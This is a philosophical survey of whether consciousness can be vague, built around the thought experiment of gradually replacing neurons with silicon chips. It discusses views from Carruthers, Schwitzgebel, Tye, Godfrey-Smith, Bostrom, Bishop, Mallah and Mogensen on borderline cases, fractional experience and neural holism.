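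Geoffrey Hall criticizes both Antony and Simon in *Is Consciousness Vague?*, using the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge. According to the review of Tye's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tye explores how vagueness in consciousness might spread upwards and prevent anyone from definitely knowing that a case is borderline. If that happens, we should expect no agreed examples even if borderline cases are common, so the lack of examples doesn't favour a sharp boundary.

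### Sharp in people, unsettled in animals

Peter Carruthers combines the all-or-nothing view of consciousness from his paper *The Negative Semantic Argument* with an unusual kind of indeterminacy. He equates phenomenal consciousness with perceptual content that the global workspace broadcasts across the brain. This theory fits the all-or-nothing view because he thinks ignition in human brains either happens or doesn't.

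A monkey's brain may broadcast information to systems that resemble ours in some respects but not others, and a salmon's systems may resemble ours less. Other species may therefore have human-like broadcasting to a degree, but Carruthers insists that phenomenal consciousness can't be present to a degree. He concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals have it. In the discussion below the post, he says the same of human infants and some adults with brain damage.

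Carruthers sees no loss in this, because he thinks experience is just the broadcasting. On his view, someone who knew everything about how a monkey's mind worked would have nothing left to find out about whether it was conscious. We could decide how closely a mind must resemble a human's to count as conscious, but we would only be deciding how to use the word "conscious".

His position is close to what others call borderline consciousness. If there is no fact about whether a monkey has experience, then "conscious" neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to. He draws a sharp boundary only for normal humans, and even there the experiments on faint words and sounds give mixed evidence for an all-or-nothing switch.

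The view doesn't make Joe a borderline case, though. Carruthers says that a creature functionally and representationally identical to himself would have whatever he has, so on his theory Joe and Robot have whatever Dave has.

### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel argues by elimination that there are borderline cases, in which it is indeterminate whether something is conscious. He rejects the three alternatives, which are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, and that there is a sharp line between the things that are and the things that aren't.

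He spends little time on the first two options, because he thinks they only postpone the choice between the last two. Someone who denies that phenomenal consciousness exists will probably still want a word for what people have when they see red and lack when their visual systems process light unconsciously. We can then ask whether that property has a sharp boundary. Someone who thinks electrons are conscious must say which collections of electrons are conscious too. If every collection is, however scattered, then the number of conscious systems that each particle in your body belongs to has around 10<sup>79</sup> digits. Most panpsychists would prefer to draw a line between conscious and nonconscious collections.

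Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line between having experience and lacking it. He points out that nearly every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that varies by degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information, how flexibly an animal learns, or how detailed a creature's representation of itself is. Nothing in these theories suggests an exact minimum needed for consciousness.

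A defender might say that consciousness appears suddenly, as ice does when water freezes. Schwitzgebel answers that even freezing has intermediate stages if we look closely enough. Freezing also changes many properties together, such as how hard the water is and whether you can cut a block out of it. If consciousness worked like that, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change suddenly and simultaneously wherever it began. We don't find such a change as a fetus develops, or as we compare simpler animals with more complex ones. Schwitzgebel accepts that the brain often changes abruptly, as when people wake, but someone who rules out borderline cases needs every transition to be perfectly sharp. If the defender instead says that consciousness appears suddenly while everything else changes slowly, consciousness starts to seem to have no effects.

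Another defence of a sharp line is that only a tiny amount of experience appears there. Schwitzgebel calls this the *Luminous Penny View*, since someone with a penny has barely more than someone with nothing, but definitely has some money. He objects that we can't find a creature with so little experience. A lizard's eyes and brain distinguish many shapes and movements, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. If we attribute consciousness to creatures simple enough to have only a tiny amount of experience, we end up close to saying that everything is conscious.

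Schwitzgebel concludes that we should by default expect borderline cases wherever a series of tiny steps connects conscious systems with ones that aren't. The replacement series is one example if Robot lacks experience. But his objection that a sharp change would have no effects doesn't count against a sharp line in this case. The series keeps memory, attention and report the same by design, so any loss of experience along it would have no effects, whether it was sudden, gradual or indeterminate. The tiny size of each physical change still counts against a sharp line. If living neurons matter, a sharp line would require an exact minimum number of them.

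The Luminous Penny View also fits gradual neuron replacement better than it fits animals, because anyone who thinks that Dave's experience fades already accepts that a system with rich visual abilities might have almost no visual experience. Schwitzgebel finds this mismatch between ability and experience odd in a lizard, and it is no less odd in Joe, but it follows if experience fades.

Someone who thinks borderline cases are impossible can take that as a reason to reject Schwitzgebel's assumption that consciousness has an ordinary natural basis. He accepts that this response is available, and addresses his argument to people who share the assumption.

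### Tye's sharp ingredient

Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021) tries to satisfy both sides. It argues that the physical conditions for consciousness are vague, but that we can't conceive of a borderline case of consciousness itself. According to Schwitzgebel's post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye had previously defended the view that consciousness is vague, though not in detail.

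His solution is to divide consciousness in two. *Consciousness\**, pronounced "consciousness star", is a bare what-it's-likeness with no content. It has no borderline cases, and it never had to arise because it belongs to the inner nature of every basic particle of matter.

Human experience also requires a state that represents something, such as the redness of a tomato, and is *poised* to guide action and thought. Consciousness\* then passes from the particles to the state as a whole. A rock has no poised representations, so it has no experience, although its particles are conscious\*. Tye compares this to a play, which may not be elegant even if every act is, because its elegance depends on how the acts fit together.

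Consciousness\* is the same everywhere, so experiences such as seeing red and seeing green differ in character only because they represent different things. As Schwitzgebel reads the theory, it can be indeterminate whether an animal has the right kind of representational states, and so whether it is conscious, even though consciousness\* itself is never vague.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads Tye as holding that the transfer of consciousness\* to the whole is also sharp, and objects that this brings back the original problem. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a representation is poised. If the transfer is sharp, it must happen at some exact point in that vague region. Any such point looks arbitrary, and Tye rejects rival theories for that same fault.

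Tye faces a difficulty on either reading. If the transfer is sharp, he has an arbitrary boundary. If it is vague, then it can be vague whether an animal has experience, which we were supposed to be unable to conceive. Adding a sharp ingredient that every rock contains doesn't make it any easier to imagine a creature that is borderline conscious.

The theory seems to imply that Robot, in the replacement series, is conscious, because silicon atoms are made of basic particles and Robot's states respond to the red uniforms and guide its behaviour as Dave's do.

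Philip Goff also connects sharpness with panpsychism. *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* (Goff 2014) starts from property dualism, which treats experience as a non-physical property of physical things. Goff argues that if vagueness is a feature of language, property dualists must hold that it is never vague whether something is conscious. As the title indicates, he thinks this leads them to panpsychism.

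### How experience could have evolved gradually

Nervous systems evolved gradually over many generations, and no animal suddenly had a complete one. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, argues that if experience is physical, it probably arose gradually too. A sudden switch in experience would look dualistic unless the biology itself went through something like a phase transition.

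Godfrey-Smith thinks that several features gradually added up to an animal with a point of view, and he sketches how this might have happened. Single cells already sense their surroundings and respond in ways that help them survive. Early animals then developed nerve networks that coordinated whole-body movement. The small freshwater polyp *Hydra* has four such networks, which don't overlap and have different functions. Later animals had more unified nervous systems and sharper senses. When an animal moves, what it senses changes, and even the worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, has circuits that take its own movement into account. This gives it a simple way to distinguish itself from the world.

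He presents much of this as an account of how experience *could* have evolved. He also doesn't want to rank animals on a single scale from less to more conscious, because an animal may have some features connected with experience and lack others, just as one organism may have a simpler body than another but a more complicated life cycle. He doesn't conclude that bacteria are conscious, and the claim that experience comes in degrees doesn't imply that they are.

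Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2016) argue that having a subjective point of view, like being a member of the United Nations, can't come in degrees. Godfrey-Smith disagrees. He thinks a point of view is a good example of something that comes in degrees, since it can become more or less definite. He also thinks some of our confidence that experience is either present or absent comes from language. The phrase "something it is like" suggests an object that must either exist or not, but he takes it to be only a way of saying that some beings experience their lives.

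The evolutionary account is compatible with a sharp boundary. The ingredients of experience could have developed gradually while experience itself, though very faint at first, definitely began in one particular animal. But a defender of this view then needs to explain why that animal had experience and its parents didn't, although they were almost the same. The appearance of an important new ability can't explain the difference, because on Godfrey-Smith's account each ability developed by small steps.

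### Testing the comparison with pregnancy

Pregnancy has borderline cases, even though it doesn't come in degrees. After a sperm enters an egg, their chromosomes take most of a day to come together. The resulting embryo divides as it travels towards the womb. About six days after fertilization it begins to attach to the lining, and embedding takes several more days.

People who count pregnancy from fertilization say that a woman is pregnant three days later, and people who count it from implantation say that she is not yet pregnant. United States federal rules on research with human subjects count it from implantation. Doctors usually date a pregnancy from the first day of the woman's last period, about two weeks before fertilization, although nobody thinks that she was pregnant then.

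Choosing one definition wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, because implantation itself takes days. Saying that pregnancy begins when the embryo's first cell touches the uterine lining would make the word more precise than it is now, and even a touch between two cells isn't instantaneous. Schwitzgebel points out that birth also takes time, so the end of pregnancy is no sharper. "Pregnant" therefore sounds all-or-nothing because nearly every woman we apply it to is far from both the beginning and the end of pregnancy.

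The example contains two kinds of indeterminacy. It may be indeterminate which process the word refers to, and each process has no exact beginning. The philosopher David Papineau argues that "conscious" is indeterminate in the first way. He compares it to a word for whale oil in a community that starts using a petroleum product that looks and burns the same. The word applies to the new product if it refers to anything that does the same job, but not if it refers to a substance from whales, and the community's earlier use of the word doesn't determine which is correct.

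In the same way, Papineau thinks, "conscious" might refer to a state of living neurons or to the functional state that always accompanies it in people. A silicon duplicate of a person has only the functional state, so it would be indeterminate whether it was conscious. Robot itself would then be an unclear case, along with the systems between it and Dave. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, defends a view that Schwitzgebel considers similar. Schwitzgebel doubts that the word's reference is indeterminate in this way. He thinks it refers to one obvious property, and that only the boundaries of that property are vague.

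Someone who thinks the presence of experience is sharp could choose a better comparison than pregnancy. Membership of the United Nations is sharper, but only because a formal decision settles when it begins, and no such decision settles when experience begins. Some physical properties are sharp without anyone's decision. Schwitzgebel gives the example of an electron in a hydrogen atom, which is either in its lowest energy state or not, setting aside some complications of quantum theory. These examples show that sharp properties are possible, but not that the presence of experience is sharp.

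A better answer for the defender is that the uncertainty about pregnancy is only about a word. Once we know where the embryo is on the third day and what its cells are doing, we know all there is to know about the woman's condition, and we can call her pregnant or not as we find useful. With a system halfway along the replacement series, we could know the position of every neuron and chip and still wonder whether the system was in pain. If it was, that fact would not depend on how we define "conscious".

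Critics reply that people might once have said the same about life. Someone who believed in a vital force would have insisted that a thing either had it or didn't, and that we couldn't settle which by deciding how to use words. Biologists stopped believing in the force and now accept that viruses are an unclear case. Godfrey-Smith expects our thinking about experience to change in a similar way.

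Tye rejects the comparison. He says we can accept that there was never a vital force, but denying consciousness in the same way would mean that nobody had ever felt anything, which is absurd. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that we would only have to give up the mistaken belief that experience involves something non-physical. Biologists likewise gave up the vital force without denying that people were alive.

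The strength of the defender's answer therefore depends on what experience is. If it is a property beyond the physical facts, something about a system could remain unsettled after we knew all its physical details, and a sharp boundary is easier to believe in. In a dissertation on vagueness and the mind, Perkins argues that strong versions of dualism can't accommodate borderline consciousness. But many people who doubt that Robot is conscious believe that experience is a biological process. They should expect its beginning and end to be as unclear as those of other biological processes, including pregnancy.

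## Answers on which the quality of experience does not fade

Chalmers objects to fading qualia because Joe would see pale pink and sincerely call it bright red. The objection fails if Joe's red stays as bright as Dave's while something else declines. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom suggests that the *amount* of experience could decline. Mogensen suggests instead that it could become less and less clear that Joe has Dave's experience, although Joe never has a weaker one.

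### Whether two brains have two headaches

Suppose two brains are in exactly the same physical state, and each would have a headache if the other didn't exist. Bostrom asks whether there are two headaches or only one. He argues for two, a view he calls *Duplication*. The opposite view, *Unification*, is that there is a single headache with two physical bases.

If Unification were true, torturing someone would add no pain to the world whenever an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance events would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Nobody could then cause any pain, because every pain would exist anyway.

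Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. Measurements put the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 kelvin by chance. We can still trust our reading, because if the temperature is 2.7 kelvin, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. But under Unification, experiences that are exactly alike count as one, so this difference in frequency disappears.

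Zuboff, the only defender of Unification that Bostrom could find, argued from small steps. In his thought experiment, two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table, and surgeons exchange small parts until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, no single exchange moves you across the table. Yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that there were two streams of experience throughout, whichever was yours.

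### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom imagines splitting a conscious computer in two to find out when a second experience appears. He assumes that a powerful enough computer running the right program would have experience. Someone divides each copper wire in this computer lengthwise with a sheet of insulation, does the same to every memory cell and logic gate, and then pulls the halves apart. Two computers are now running the same program, so there are two experiences.

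The second experience must appear when the insulation goes in, because the halves already work separately before anyone moves them. Without insulation, current can get around a blockage in the upper half of a wire by flowing through the lower half. Insulation prevents this, so each half would respond on its own to a different input. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022), in *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, describe a computer built from water-based logic gates that raises the same question. A switch slices it into two identical computers and rejoins them without changing the amount of matter.

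If someone insulates one component at a time, some stretches of circuitry become independent before others. There might then be a second experience of a sound but not yet of a colour. Each copied fragment would be complete. If instead the insulation is equally thin everywhere and lets each signal through with a certain probability, no fragment separates before any other. Bostrom asks whether there could then be, say, 1.78 experiences.

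Bostrom thinks a single unreliable computer raises the same problem. An AND gate should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. He describes a gate that gives the right output with probability 0.99. A program that needs 1,000 such gate operations would run perfectly about once in 23,000 attempts. A program complex enough for experience would run perfectly far less often, but his argument requires only that a perfect run be possible.

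Bostrom assumes that the program produces experience when its gates are fully reliable. If every gate's output were a coin toss, a perfect run would be an accident, and the machine wouldn't be carrying out the program. Between these extremes, the machine can't have some fragments of the experience and lack others, because all its gates are equally unreliable. Bostrom also finds it implausible that the whole experience would vanish at one exact level of reliability. He concludes that the amount of experience varies smoothly with reliability, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind.

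He gives no formula for this amount. As an illustration, it could be 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that each gate is right. The amount is then 1 for perfect gates, 0.98 for the gates in his example, 0.85 when *p* is 0.925, 0.3 when *p* is 0.65, and 0 for gates that are right half the time.

Suppose the program produces a pain. A perfect run with *p* at 0.65 contains 0.3 units of it, but the pain feels no milder. Ten such runs contain as much pain as three runs on a reliable computer. For Bostrom, there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people have it.

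He also considers the view that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable machine carries out the program. Even on that view, he thinks we could adopt fractional numbers of minds as a more precise version of our ordinary concept.

### Joe with less of Dave's experience

If the amount of experience depends on the share of living neurons, and 40 per cent of Joe's neurons are left, he has 0.4 units of Dave's experience. The uniforms look as bright to him as they do to Dave, so he is right to call them bright. He also doesn't have the horrified thoughts of Searle's patient. Bostrom considers this a more plausible account of how Joe's qualia could fade. He claims that it undermines Chalmers's argument for organizational invariance, which might still be true for other reasons.

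However, the computer examples give no reason to expect the amount of experience to fall in Joe's case. His chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace, and if running the right program is enough for experience, Robot has a full unit of it. The share of living neurons would matter only on a different theory, which Bostrom doesn't offer.

Mogensen objects that we also need to know what happens at the end of the series. If reducing the amount of experience always preserves its character, Robot has an experience with that character too. If the character stays the same only until the final step, a vivid experience ends when surgeons replace one neuron. Bostrom doesn't dispute Chalmers's rejection of such sudden endings.

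A defender of the proposal could answer that the final step removes very little. If a hundred billion people with the same headache recovered one at a time, the last recovery would end a full-strength headache but reduce the total pain by no more than each earlier recovery did. On this view, no law of nature has to contain a jump. This is reasonable if fractional experiences make sense, but the comparison with people doesn't show that they do. The last person to recover has a whole brain and a whole headache, whereas the last living neuron in the series would have to support a hundred-billionth of an experience that is still as vivid as Dave's.

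### Deleting unused instructions

In a perfect run, an unreliable gate does exactly what a reliable one would have done. The amount of experience therefore depends partly on what the gates *could* have done. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that unrealized possibilities make no difference to experience.

He starts with a simple machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel clicks through positions 1, 2 and 3 unless a brake holds it, and a lamp lights at one of them. A full description of the machine has to cover every position with the brake on and with the brake off. But if the wheel starts at 1 and the brake stays off, the machine just repeats 1, 2, 3.

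A counter that advances from 1 to 6 can match this sequence if we label its states 1 and 4 as "position 1", 2 and 5 as "position 2", and 3 and 6 as "position 3". The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we could label the changing states of any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, in this way. So if going through the right sequence of states were enough for experience, a rock would have every experience that a program could produce.

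The usual reply is that the labels cover only one run. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* explains that a device that produces 9 from 3 × 3 is multiplying only if it would also have given the right answers for other inputs.

Bishop answers with his own version of the fading qualia argument. A robot, R1, runs a program that copies the functional organization of a conscious being. R1 looks at a red square throughout the test, so we know all its inputs in advance. An engineer deletes branches of the program that R1 won't take. After enough deletions, R1 has become R2, which can go through only one fixed sequence of states but does exactly what R1 does during the test.

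Bishop imagines turning robot R1 into robot R2 by deleting instructions that are never used. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, one of these deletions must change what a robot in between experiences. Bishop thinks this is implausible, so he holds that R1 and R2 must have the same experience. But a rock can go through a sequence of states that matches R2's, so he concludes that if running a program were enough for experience, experience would be everywhere. He takes this to refute functionalism.

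*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reports a point in favour of his premise, which is that anaesthetics presumably work by silencing neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent.

Chalmers replies that the deletions turn R1 into a wind-up toy and gradually destroy its beliefs. The fading qualia argument depends on Joe keeping his beliefs, so it doesn't apply to R2. Bishop considers a robot whose camera link fails, so that its program receives the image of a red square whatever is in front of it. The robot no longer responds to what it faces, but its program runs as before, so its experience should be unchanged. That seems right, but the robot could still process a different image if its memory contained one. The deletions remove that ability, so the failed link doesn't show that the deletions also leave experience unchanged.

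### Partial brains

In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah describes a version of the series in which parts of an artificial brain stop responding to their inputs and just pass through predetermined states, like a recording. He is a functionalist and wants to resist Bishop's conclusion, but he doesn't think Chalmers's reply is enough. Surgeons could replace only the parts of the brain that handle vision and leave the parts that form beliefs intact, so the system would keep its beliefs about what it sees.

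Mallah thinks the dummy parts are a distraction. He removes them and supplies the remaining brain with the signals it would have received from the missing parts, so everything left works as it did in the whole brain. As the surgeons remove more, the brain's experience can't stay the same, since eventually there is no brain. It also seems implausible that all of the experience would vanish at one small step. He concludes that the experience becomes *partial*.

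He illustrates this with mental arithmetic. Someone with a whole brain thinks that 23 plus 45 equals 68, with nothing to carry. If surgeons removed the parts that deal with the second digit, the remaining brain would work out that twenty-something plus forty-something is sixty-something. It would receive the signal that there is nothing to carry, so it would take the sum to be complete.

A partial brain without a visual system would likewise believe that it was seeing. Mallah accepts this and concludes that a conscious system can be badly wrong about its own experience. In his view, Bishop's dummy parts contribute no more than missing parts do, so Bishop's series is equivalent to a series of smaller and smaller partial brains, and experience can disappear over the course of it.

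Someone who thinks that only neurons support experience can say the same about Joe. The neurons next to his chips receive the same signals as the neurons next to a gap in a partial brain. If chips contribute nothing to experience, Joe's experience should shrink in the same way. The remaining experience might be as vivid as before, although Mallah allows that it could also become fuzzier. Chalmers can still reply that mistakes in a partial brain are no precedent for Joe's, because Joe has a complete working mind and a partial brain doesn't.

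Mallah also uses Chalmers's reply to Bishop against Chalmers himself. If deleting unused instructions gradually destroys a robot's beliefs, perhaps replacing neurons gradually destroys Joe's. Joe wouldn't then have false beliefs about his experience, because he would be losing the beliefs too. But Mallah's reply, unlike Chalmers's, has to assume that believing something also requires living neurons. The deletions change how the robot would respond to other inputs, whereas Joe's chips preserve every response that his neurons would have made.

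### A bronze statue that turns to gold

Mogensen looks for an answer on which Joe is never wrong about his experience. He imagines a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some stage, it is indeterminate whether the statue is still bronze, and so whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal. But there is definitely no bronze of anyone else there, because the statue never looks like anyone else.

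He describes the series from Dave to Robot in the same way:

1. Dave's experience of the game *is* a certain pattern of activity across his brain, just as water is H<sub>2</sub>O. A different substance that looked and tasted the same wouldn't be water, and the same pattern in different materials wouldn't be Dave's experience.
2. Replacing neurons doesn't turn this pattern into a different one. So if Joe has any experience, it is exactly like Dave's.
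3. What counts as brain activity is vague. Somewhere in the middle of the series, it is indeterminate whether a mixture of neurons and chips is still a brain.
4. For systems there, it is therefore indeterminate whether they have Dave's experience, and definite that they have no other. So it is indeterminate whether they have any experience at all.
5. By the end of the series, there is definitely no brain activity, and definitely no experience.

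The first step relies on a biological theory of consciousness. Mogensen uses neurons only as an example, and the same reasoning works if experience requires some other kind of living matter, since what counts as living matter is also vague.

According to supervaluationism, a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. This allows the minimum number of neurons for a brain to be vague without qualia fading. Suppose that Dave has 100 billion neurons, Joe has 50 billion, and we could reasonably set the minimum anywhere from just over 30 billion to 70 billion. If we set it at 40 billion, Joe has a brain, sees bright red, and is right to say so. If we set it at 60 billion, he has no experience, like Robot. He doesn't see pale pink and call it bright red on any choice of minimum, so "Joe is conscious and wrong about his experience" is false on all of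 them.

The account also avoids a sudden end at any particular neuron. The replacement that leaves Joe with one neuron fewer than 50 billion ends his experience if the minimum is exactly 50 billion, but makes no difference if the minimum is any of the other 40 billion or so numbers. So it isn't true that this replacement ends his experience, and the same goes for every other replacement.

Suppose a statement's degree of truth is the share of acceptable minimums on which it holds. Then "Joe has Dave's experience" is true to degree 0.5. With 60 billion neurons left, the degree is 0.75, and with 40 billion it is 0.25. Each replacement in this range lowers it by one forty-billionth. Mogensen can therefore say that experience declines gradually in this sense, even though no colour grows paler.

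Unlike Bostrom's amounts, these degrees don't add up across people. If two people each have half a unit of the same headache, there is one unit of headache in total, but if it is true to degree 0.5 that each of them has a headache, that doesn't make one definite headache.

### The cut-off that remains

A supervaluationist must still accept that some single replacement ends Dave's vivid experience, just as they must accept that there is a smallest heap. This seems acceptable if experience is brain activity. A supervaluationist also has to say that some single replacement turns a brain into something else, but nobody would infer from this that the laws of nature contain a jump, because the jump comes from making the word "brain" precise.

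This solution is harder to accept if experience is something additional to the brain, connected to it by a law. The law would then have to produce either a definite experience or none, regardless of what we decided to call a brain. The solution therefore helps people who identify experience with a biological process much more than it helps dualists who think that neurons matter.

The example also has a sharp line between definite and indeterminate cases, because a system with 70 billion neurons definitely has experience, while it is indeterminate whether a system with one neuron fewer does. A supervaluationist can answer that it is also vague which minimums are acceptable. This answer makes the line impossible to locate but doesn't obviously remove it.

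Joe may still be wrong about something, since he will say that he is *definitely* conscious. Mogensen isn't troubled by this, because anyone who denies organizational invariance already accepts that Robot says the same thing falsely. Chalmers's principle generalizes from ordinary conscious beings, and we have no agreed examples of beings for whom it is indeterminate whether they are conscious.

Chalmers doubts that such beings could exist. Mogensen replies that assuming they are impossible comes close to begging the question here. Since what counts as brain activity is clearly vague, anyone who thinks experience is a form of brain activity already has good reason to expect borderline cases.

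### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Someone who thinks that vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries can't use this solution. On that view, one particular replacement turns a brain into something else, and Dave's vivid experience ends at that step. Mogensen argues that this wouldn't be absurd either.

He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again in pencil, pressing more lightly each time, until he leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but each sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow, until there is no sentence and so no description.

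The pencil marks are the *vehicle*, and the sentence's meaning is its *content*. Mogensen thinks experiences have vehicles and contents too. When Dave sees a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, his experience represents something yellow and triangular without being yellow or triangular itself. So as chips replace neurons, the vehicle could degrade while the experience still represents bright colours and loud noises. When too little of the vehicle is left, all the content disappears at once.

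We also shouldn't be surprised that Joe notices nothing. If you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you end up attending to the blue of the sky. Philosophers call this the *transparency* of experience. Mogensen assumes only that noticing features of an experience apart from its content is rare or difficult. Joe's experience has the same content as Dave's, so we should expect Joe to miss a difference in the vehicle.

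By making a sudden end easier to understand, the analogy answers the objection that a vivid experience could end in one small step only if its colours had already faded. Mogensen thinks the analogy is better supported than Sebastián and Martínez's equation, because it relies on general facts about how contents relate to their vehicles.

However, the last page has no pencil marks, whereas Robot's chips carry signals as strong as Dave's, and those signals presumably still represent the yellow jerseys. Mogensen allows for this by saying that an unconscious vehicle with similar content may take over. But the analogy doesn't explain why a silicon vehicle would be unconscious, as the blank page explains why the sentence is gone, so that explanation has to come from the biological theory. The analogy can be used to defend the theory against the charge that it implies something absurd, but it gives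 no reason to believe the theory.

### Replacing the visual neurons first

The pencil marks fade evenly across the sentence. If someone rubbed out the word "yellow" first, a reader could still learn from the rest that Teru is wearing brightly colored socks. Similarly, the surgeons could replace all the neurons that handle vision before any others.

If experience is a pattern of brain activity, neuron replacement should apparently make Joe resemble a patient with Anton syndrome, who is blind without knowing it but otherwise conscious. Mallah's partial brains suggest the same. Joe would then be definitely conscious but wrong about much of his experience, so Chalmers's argument would work against the biological theory after all.

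To avoid this, Mogensen relies on *neural holism*. He holds that the activity in Dave's auditory neurons produces the experience of the crowd's roar only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity that combines information from many areas. Replacing the visual neurons leaves this larger pattern in place, with visual information still in it. So if the mixed pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has Dave's whole experience, including the bright red. If it definitely doesn't, he has no experience. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any part of Dave's experience.

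People with damage to the visual cortex are an obvious challenge, because they lose visual experience but can still hear. Mogensen answers that the overall pattern in their brains is different and no longer contains visual information, but is definitely an experience because it is made entirely of neurons. In Joe's case, however, the chips still contribute visual information to the overall pattern.

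This answer has the surprising consequence that replacing a patient's visual areas with chips could affect whether the patient hears. Suppose that the visual areas make up half of the network that produces experience, and that a network in which half the parts are chips is a borderline brain. A patient with ruined visual areas definitely hears a friend's voice. Surgeons then replace the ruined areas with chips that restore every visual signal. It is now indeterminate whether the patient hears anything, even though the auditory neurons are undamaged. If the visual areas made up only a tenth of the network, and nine-tenths living neurons were definitely enough for a brain, the same operation would restore full visual experience, even though chips would process all the visual signals. Whether silicon can support seeing would then depend on how many living neurons there are elsewhere in the brain.

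### The case for and against holism

Mogensen derives neural holism from *phenomenal holism*, the view that a person's total experience at a given moment is basic and that its parts are conscious only because they belong to it. Searle similarly describes individual experiences as bumps in a single field of consciousness. If a total experience is a brain-wide pattern and the experiences within it are parts of that pattern, then phenomenal holism implies that those parts are conscious only as parts of such a pattern.

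The philosopher Tim Bayne's version of holism suggests that a particular experience can't carry over from one total experience to another. Mogensen needs only a weaker version, on which a pain can persist while everything else in a person's experience changes, but must belong to some total experience at each moment. Similarly, a sound wave can pass from air into water, but must always be in some medium.

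Supporters argue that holism explains the unity of consciousness. At a game, for example, you have a single experience that includes both seeing the players and hearing the crowd. Holism also fits the global workspace theory. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, so Mogensen concludes that he is in no position to use the fading qualia argument against biological theories.

This conclusion may be premature, because holism leaves open which whole counts. After surgeons replace Joe's visual neurons, his remaining neurons still connect hearing, smell, pain and thought across much of his brain. They could form a smaller whole with its own total experience, which includes sound but not colour. Every part of that experience would depend on the whole, as phenomenal holism requires. To rule this out, Mogensen needs the larger pattern of neurons and chips to take priority over the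 smaller pattern of neurons alone, even though only neurons can support experience. Integrated information theory has a rule for choosing between overlapping systems, but a biological theory would need its own reason to favour the larger pattern.

Others reject holism altogether. If Lamme is right that local activity is enough for visual experience, a total experience could be built from parts that are each conscious independently. But appealing to Lamme would help Chalmers little because, as Mogensen argues, Lamme's theory also weakens the link between experience and judgment that the fading qualia argument needs.

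Geoffrey Lee argues against holism without relying on local theories, and he thinks even the global workspace theory is compatible with independently conscious parts. Mogensen believes his own weaker version of holism escapes Lee's objections, but he doesn't show this in detail. He also grants that one can reject holism without begging the question against biological theories, but he doesn't think one can reject borderline cases without doing so.

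Ned Block, whom Mogensen calls arguably the most prominent defender of a biological theory, favours an account of the brain much like Lamme's. That account fits poorly with neural holism. Block instead answers Chalmers by accepting that Joe could be badly wrong about his own experience.
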